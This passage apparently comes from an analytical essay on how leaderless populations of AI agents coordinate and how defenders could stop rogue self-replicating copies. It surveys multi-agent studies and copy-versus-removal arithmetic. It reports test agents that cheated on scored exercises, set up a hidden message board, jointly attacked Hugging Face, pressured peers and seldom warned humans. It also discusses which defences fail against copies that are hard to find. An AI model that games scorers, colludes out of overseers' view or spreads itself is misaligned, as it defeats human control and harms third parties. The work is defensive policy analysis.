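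Checking work takes many turns, whether or not a coordinator does it. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, a decentralized team 26 and a centralized team 28. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that once a team exceeds three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason well. That limit arises largely because the team divides a fixed budget. A population that spreads to new machines adds computing power with every member, so its agents would not have to share in the same way, although they would still have more messages to read.

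In one of the study's smaller experiments, on web research tasks, the researchers gave some teams a strong model as orchestrator and weak ones as workers, and did the reverse for others. Teams with strong workers did better in all three companies' model families. If this is also true of other tasks, a weaker agent could often replace a lost orchestrator, and Price's second condition for a worthwhile target, that succession is difficult, would not be met. However, in Anthropic's test of self-spreading models, the small models could not finish the job without a large one directing them.

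### Keeping track of who promised what

Two papers from October 2026 look more closely at what an orchestrator does and whether agents can do it for one another. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common failure of decentralized teams, in which one agent passes a job to another, the job goes wrong, and neither is responsible for noticing or fixing it.

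The proposed remedy is to record each handover as a commitment with duties on both sides. Suppose agent A asks agent B for a sales figure. B has no duties until it accepts. It must then do the work and report any trouble, while A must follow B's progress, check the result and find another agent if B fails. B can pass part of the job to agent C, and then has the same duties toward C that A has toward B. This makes some agent responsible for every part of the plan, even though no agent sees all of it.

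The researchers tested this method on GPT-5.4 and on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The most relevant tests used everyday digital work, with the necessary tools divided at random so that no agent could finish alone. On the Claw-Eval benchmark, the method scored 72.8 with GPT-5.4, compared with 66.5 for AgentVerse and 54.0 for AutoGen, which the researchers treat as centralized. With the small model, it scored 63.0, compared with 44.3 for AgentVerse, the best of its rivals. Its advantage mostly disappeared where one agent could do the whole job. With GPT-5.4, it tied for first on competition mathematics and came slightly behind the leader on a programming test.

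A leaderless team did well only when it had good rules for handing over work, and people had written those rules in advance. Removing the center does not explain these results, since four other decentralized methods in the same comparison scored between 44 and 51 on Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4, below both AutoGen and AgentVerse. When Nguyen and colleagues took away the message protocol that agents use to make and revise commitments, their method's score fell from 72.8 to 46.7.

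The paper also measures whether agents fix the problems they notice. Agents in a system called GPTSwarm reported 95 percent of tool failures and changed course after 95 percent of them, but only a third of those changes solved the problem. When agents made explicit commitments, two-thirds of the changes worked. The German anarchists who kept losing couriers in the 1880s had a similar difficulty fixing a problem they had noticed.

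In more than a third of the runs that the researchers examined, the agents did not remain equals. Work centered on a specialist hub in about 24 percent of runs, one agent delegated to all the rest in another 10 percent, and a hierarchy formed in 3 percent. But such a hub forms during one task and may not outlast it, so an opponent who identified it might find a different hub on the next task.

### Degrees of delegation

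Nguyen and colleagues were testing a system they had invented, and the systems they compared it with differed in many ways besides having a center. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the amount of delegated authority while holding more of the setup constant. They used the same five agents throughout, all running the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B, and set a parameter, *d*, between 0 and 1.

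At *d* = 0, the whole task goes to a centralized system in which a controller plans the work, picks the workers and reviews their output. At *d* = 1, it goes to AgentNet, a decentralized system in which each agent decides whether to do a job, split it or forward it to a neighbor. For values in between, a coordinator breaks the task into pieces and sends each piece to one of the two systems at random. Up to *d* = 0.5, the pieces are small, and each goes to AgentNet with probability 2*d*. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger and the probability is 2*d* − 1, so at *d* = 0.75 about half of them go to AgentNet.

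Neither extreme was consistently better. AgentNet scored 95 percent against 22 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, but 48 against 62 on competition mathematics and 4 against 24 on a benchmark called SMFR. The two were almost level on graduate-level science and engineering questions. On a fifth set of questions, MMLU-Pro, the result depended on which past tasks the agents had learned from. AgentNet scored 84 against 66 in one case and averaged 64 against 71 in the other, where its two runs scored 82 and 46. An intermediate setting had the highest average in five of the six comparisons.

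The gains from combining central control with autonomy seem to come from adding a coordinator rather than from the mixture itself. Accuracy on BBH rose from 22 percent at *d* = 0 to 75 percent at *d* = 0.0001, even though a piece then has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of going to AgentNet and practically all the work still goes to the centralized system. The main change was that a coordinator split the task and combined the answers. At the other end, accuracy on SMFR fell from about 30 percent to 4 percent when *d* went from 0.9999 to 1 and the coordinator was removed. Peng and colleagues warn that their results don't show that mixing the two systems causes the gains.

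Every intermediate setting has a coordinator, so the relevant comparison for a population without a center is between *d* = 1 and all other settings. AgentNet may also be a poor example of what decentralized agents can do. It was one of the four weaker decentralized methods in the other October paper, scoring 49.1 on Claw-Eval, while the method based on commitments scored 72.8.

### Conventions that nobody sets

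Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed that AI agents can form simple shared conventions without anyone proposing them. They repeatedly drew pairs of agents from a population and asked each agent to pick a name from a list. Both gained if the names matched and lost if they didn't, and each remembered only its own recent games. Over many games, whole populations settled on one name. Some names were more likely to become the convention even when individual agents showed no preference for them.

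The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of these committed agents, they could overturn the convention even as a minority. An invented example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name it met in most of its last five games. If 10 percent of the population is committed to a new name, few ordinary agents meet it in at least three of their last five games, and its use stalls at about 11 percent. If 20 percent is committed, enough ordinary agents switch that others meet the new name more often and switch too, until everyone uses it.

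A few members can therefore change what a leaderless population does without giving any orders. But choosing a name is unusually easy, because no agent prefers a particular name as long as they all use the same one. The copies that Anthropic told to rewrite one program in different languages had conflicting goals, and many of them fought.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents organized itself, although OpenAI, which was running them, had meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Some exercises were impossible, and agents that received one often looked for a way to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five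 days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran the same unreleased OpenAI model.

The agents soon divided up the work. About ten hours after one agent set up the board, another agent with the same exercise arrived, received a file of the first agent's research and became its designated successor. The successor sorted the possible ways of cheating into separate projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator.

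One coordinator was an informal leader, much like the core members of Earth First! in Manchester. METR estimates that it sent about 20 percent of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5 percent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become active. One of the others gained its position by making a breakthrough in the attack. Hundreds of agents had already dropped other projects that day after reading that a method worked, so a posted result could redirect the group as effectively as an order.

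The agents developed some rules of their own, including using words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with one another's use of shared resources, and naming an owner for some jobs. The rules worked only partly. The main coordinator noted "too many duplicate efforts", and some attempts at cooperation turned into conflict.

Human movements struggle to find people who will take risks for the rest. On the board, some agents acted as recruiters and persuaded others to run experiments that could ruin those agents' chances of passing. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent that reasoned "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. The agents who agreed often had less to lose than this suggests, because recruiters looked for those with little of their budget left, and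 told at least one that it could no longer score anyway.

Few agents are known to have objected. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer that draws on METR's data, counts at least twenty transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. It quotes three agents that considered warning a human, and says METR found no evidence that any of them tried. The count may miss others, since an agent can decline to join without writing down a reason. Even so, the one documented refusal mentioned earlier seems to have been unusual.

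The agents also shared a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers that the exercises required. They held back because they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they got each answer. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented this check, so the answers would have been accepted. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. More messages did not correct the error, because newcomers learned it from the board.

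METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent could not have reached, but it never found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and warn that it may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

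### When agents disappear

None of the laboratory studies was designed to measure the effect of removing agents from a team. The teams were small, with at most nine agents in Kim's study, sixteen in Nguyen's and five in Peng's, and all the members were supposed to cooperate. A hunted population would have to cope with missing members, planted informers and false messages while it worked.

The designs suggest that a centralized team that lost its orchestrator would be like a star network without its hub, unless another agent took over. Under Nguyen's method, an agent whose helper vanished would be responsible for finding a replacement. But if the agent that gave out the work vanished, its helpers could be left with results that no agent was waiting for. Each agent in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had tools that others lacked, which would make any loss worse. Identical copies with the same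 tools would be easier to replace. The failures in that experiment were tools that stopped working, which is a milder test than losing the agent that uses them.

The closest thing to a real test of how agents work without coordinators came at the end of the Hugging Face incident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. The stopped runs included those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators could explain the drop, but many other agents had stopped too, and the remaining ones had found little that helped them with the scorer. Measuring how much the coordinators mattered would require stopping only them and leaving the other agents running.

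## Stopping a population that has no leader

If no agent matters more than the others, an opponent has to remove agents faster than new ones appear, and it makes little difference which ones. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) quotes at length an October 2003 memo in which Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, asked whether the United States was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists each day than radical clerics were recruiting. Nobody could count the recruits, and nobody has a reliable way to count rogue copies of an AI model either, but we can still work out with simple arithmetic how fast a defender would have to remove them.

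### Copying against removal

Let *N* be the number of running copies, *g* the rate at which each copy adds new ones, and *r* the rate at which defenders shut copies down. Then

*dN*/*dt* = (*g* − *r*)*N*.

This is a continuous version of the formula that Crawley and Tanaka use for agents that replicate independently. Suppose copies double every ten days, an invented figure. Then *g* is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069, and the population shrinks only if defenders remove more than about 6.9 percent of it every day. If they remove 5 percent a day, it still doubles every 36 days. At 10 percent it shrinks, but 100,000 copies would take more than a year to fall to one.

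A single large sweep achieves surprisingly little. If defenders remove 60 percent of the copies in one day and then stop, the population recovers in

10 × log₂(1 / 0.4) ≈ 13 days.

If copies double every ten days, a sweep that removes 99 percent of them gives defenders only 66 days before the population recovers. Slowing the copying makes both daily removal and single sweeps more effective. If copies double every twenty days instead, defenders need to remove only about 3.5 percent a day to stop growth, and the population takes 26 days to recover from a sweep that removes 60 percent.

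The work required grows with the population. Removing 6.9 percent of the copies each day means finding 69 a day in a population of 1,000, but 6,900 a day in a population of 100,000. A team that can shut down 500 a day will defeat a population of 7,000 but not one of 7,500, so a delay can let the population grow too large for the team to stop. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, find no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

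Closing a shared dependency can remove many copies at once and slow the rest. The table starts with 10,000 copies that double every ten days, while defenders remove 5 percent a day throughout. The figures are again invented.

| What else defenders do on the first day | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31,900 |
| Remove 60 percent in one sweep | 12,700 |
| Close a dependency, which halves the copying rate but removes no copies | 4,000 |
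| Close a dependency, which removes 60 percent and halves the copying rate | 1,600 |

Slowing the copying does more here than removing most of the population, because the same daily effort, which was too small before, is then large enough.

The model is least reliable when the population is very large or very small. A large population may run short of computers it can use. If copying slows steadily to zero as the population nears a ceiling, removing 5 percent a day holds it at about 28 percent of that ceiling, so an effort too weak to eliminate the copies can still limit their number. A small population of agents that depend on joint attempts may have the critical size that Crawley and Tanaka describe, below which it shrinks on its own. Biologists call this an Allee effect. A sweep that takes the population below that size could then eliminate it.

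The equation also never reaches zero, whereas a real population can die out by chance once only a few copies remain. Even then, someone could start new copies from a stored file of weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that even if only a limited group had received a dangerous model's weights, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult.

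### How armed groups have ended

Jones and Libicki of RAND studied 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. In 268 cases the group had ended and most of its members had given up terrorism. The researchers judged the main reason to be a move into politics in 43 percent of these cases, arrests or killings by police and intelligence agencies in 40 percent, victory in 10 percent, and military force in 7 percent.

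They left out groups that ended because their members joined or founded other terrorist groups. They also report that about 62 percent of all the groups had ended, so they must have left out roughly 130. Counting those would lower the share of groups that ended through politics to about 29 percent, and through policing to about 27 percent. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how terrorism stops, but AI agents that lose one way of working together might also regroup in another.

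The study can't show how leaderless movements end, because its definition of a terrorist group requires at least some command and control. Choosing one main reason for each group's end also takes judgment, because one cause can lead to another. Jones and Libicki acknowledge that police pressure can push people toward peaceful methods. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German who took part in the 1975 seizure of oil ministers in Vienna, gave up terrorism partly because he was tired of living on the run.

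Politics was the most common route, but it has the weakest counterpart for AI agents. Governments reached settlements mostly with groups that had narrow aims, and a headless population has nobody who could accept terms for all its members. Offers to individuals are more promising. In the 1980s Italy gave shorter sentences to terrorists who provided information, and 389 had accepted by 1989. The nearest equivalent might be a deal with the people who launched the agents, if the agents still obey them. In Ånestrand's fictional scenario, some countries let rogue agents work. The scenario's only peace settlement is with a single, very advanced system, which receives territory in space.

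Some AI populations could end by achieving their goals, since an agent with a limited task might finish it and stop. Several Armenian militant groups disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, although the groups had played no part in the collapse. But an agent told to earn money has no natural stopping point.

Military force worked more often against groups large enough to fight an insurgency. The book gives its share of those groups' endings as 19 percent in one place and 25 percent in another. Most groups were smaller than that. Nearly two-thirds had fewer than 100 members, and an army that occupied an area tended to drive them somewhere else. The AI counterpart would be disabling networks or power supplies that everybody uses.

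Policing carries over best to AI populations. Jones and Libicki credit the police with a permanent local presence and better intelligence than soldiers have. The companies that rent out computers, process payments and provide models are best placed to notice unusual activity by AI agents, so much of the police work would fall to them.

### Money, shelter and supporters

Armed groups need money, safe houses and recruits, and governments can make it a crime to provide them. AI agents similarly need payments and hosting, and may benefit from human helpers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms, along with publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue systems. Organizations that deploy agents can also act before anything goes wrong. *Risks and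 Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests limiting the number of agents and their total spending, but describes rogue replication as being at the edge of what such organizations can handle.

If agents run their own weights, defenders can deny them only hosting and money. According to *The Closing Window*, preventing people from using a released model could become effectively impossible if it is small enough to run on unmonitored computers. No one has tried any of these measures against a spreading population of agents, so the halved copying rate in the table is a guess at their effect.

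The companies involved may not want to help. In Ånestrand's scenario, cloud providers oppose identity checks because rogue agents are profitable customers. The scenario is invented, but the conflict of interest is plausible, and a law would probably have to deal with it.

When many groups lose a service they share, they may replace it, as many criminals did after losing an encrypted phone network. *You Killed the Tool. Not the Problem* (Abu Nowar, 2026) describes how French and Dutch authorities penetrated EncroChat, a network that criminals across Europe relied on, and intercepted millions of messages. In June 2020 EncroChat discovered this and told its users to get rid of their phones. Many later moved to a rival, Sky ECC, and by mid-February 2021 the authorities were monitoring about 70,000 users there. Abu Nowar concludes that analysts should ask what criminals used the lost service for,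 since they still needed to do it.

This makes closures look less powerful than they do in the table. If the copies in the last row found a replacement after 20 days and went back to doubling every ten days, there would be about 6,400 of them on day 60 instead of 1,600, and their number would be rising. That is still half as many as after the sweep alone. Defenders might also prefer to watch a shared service for a while, since the messages intercepted from EncroChat helped hundreds of investigations.

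### The cost to everyone else

Rogue agents would share most of their hosts and payment channels with lawful users, who would greatly outnumber them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are rogue agents. A check that blocks 95 percent of the agents and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everyone else would block 950 agents and 9,990 lawful customers. When rogue agents are rare, even a check with a low error rate can easily block more lawful users than agents.

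*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect at most one data center. The next might close cloud regions or cut parts of a network, and the most severe shut down infrastructure such as power, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall between the first two classes, because agents that have spread beyond one data center are unlikely to be confined to two or three. A scattered population could therefore force a government to choose quickly between measures too narrow to stop it and measures that hurt many people.

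The broadest measures might not work. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines how the United States could respond quickly and alone to a catastrophic AI system that had spread around the world. One option is to damage electronics with nuclear explosions in space, but he roughly estimates that it would take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would shield many of the machines, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

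Defenders could also try to shut down the internet, but it has few, if any, central points of failure, so they would face the same difficulty as with the agents. Vermeer adds that a shutdown would contain the rogue system without eradicating it, and people would then have to organize its eradication without the internet. He also considers specialized AI programs that would spread from machine to machine, either to use up the computing power that rogue copies need or to delete those copies. In the model's terms, the first kind would lower *g* and the second would raise *r*. Both are speculative, and their makers could lose control of them too.

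Officials seem to want something more selective than a wide shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played presidential advisers during a massive cyberattack, later traced to spreading AI agents. Participants doubted that the government could order a wide shutdown of vulnerable machines and asked how to close only the riskiest ones. They also asked how their emergency measures would affect society, and in two of the exercises they discussed what shutdown switches would mean for civil rights. The agents in the scenario never communicated, so the players had to guess the agents' goals. Such exercises can show what decision-makers feel they lack, but not whether a selective shutdown would stop the agents.

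Temporary measures would be less disruptive. Gruetzemacher compares some of them to the automatic halts that stop trading when a stock market falls too fast. He recommends these mainly for accidents, such as when interactions between agents run out of control but no agent is resisting people. If agents do resist, he argues, lifting restrictions too early would bring back the original problem. In the copying model, too, a pause that stops copying but removes no agents only delays the growth.

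### Which copies survive

The model's worst assumption is probably that all copies are equally easy to find. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 copies are easy to find, and defenders remove 15 percent of those a day but only 3 percent of the other 1,000. Copies still double every ten days when left alone. At first defenders remove 13.8 percent of the population a day, twice what they seem to need to stop its growth.

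| Day | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total | Removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,380 |
| 24 | 1,300 | 2,570 | 3,870 | 270 |
| 60 | 70 | 10,580 | 10,650 | 330 |

For more than three weeks the campaign seems to be working, but by day 60 the population is larger than when the campaign began, and nearly all of it is hard to find. This can happen without any copy learning anything or planning to hide, as long as some copies are harder to find at the start and pass that trait on to their own copies.

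Hard-to-find copies might also replicate more slowly, perhaps because they avoid the cheapest hosts. If so, selection would be weaker than in the table, and if they replicated at less than 3 percent a day, their numbers would fall too. Measures that slow all copying have an advantage because they also affect copies that nobody has found. Halving the copying rate in this example would leave about 1,300 copies on day 60.

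Defenders can influence which kinds of agents survive by choosing which to pursue first. Ånestrand expects governments and AI companies to start with the most harmful agents, which is his main reason for giving only 3 percent of his imagined population destructive aims. If doing harm makes an agent conspicuous, this pressure will favor agents that do less of it, but defenders would also miss an agent that stays quiet now and does harm later.

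### Counting copies and counting damage

Price measured whether groups survived, and Johnston measured whether wars ended. A campaign against AI agents could similarly succeed on one measure and fail on another. Suppose each of the 3,000 destructive agents in Ånestrand's population of 100,000 does 100 times as much damage as each of the others. If defenders removed nine-tenths of the destructive agents, the population would fall by less than 3 percent and the damage by 68 percent. If the remaining population then grew by 30 percent, it would be larger than before the campaign but would do less than half the original damage.

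Damage can also rise while the population shrinks. Defenders might remove 60,000 of the less harmful agents because they are easier to catch, while the destructive ones double to 6,000. The population would then fall by 57 percent and the damage would rise by 60 percent.

The number of copies that defenders shut down is the easiest figure to collect and perhaps the most misleading. In the example with hard-to-find copies, daily removals fell by three-quarters in 60 days, even though more copies were running at the end than at the start. An official who saw only the removals might conclude that few copies were left. Damage is harder to hide, but investigators have to work out who caused it, and the players in the RAND exercises badly wanted help with that.

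Gruetzemacher accepts that rogue systems may survive the first stage of a response, as long as they can no longer operate freely. At that stage, the amount of damage is a better guide than the number of surviving copies to whether the restrictions are working and justify the burden they place on other people. The number of copies becomes more important when a government wants to lift the restrictions, because copies that have done no harm for months could still start spreading again.
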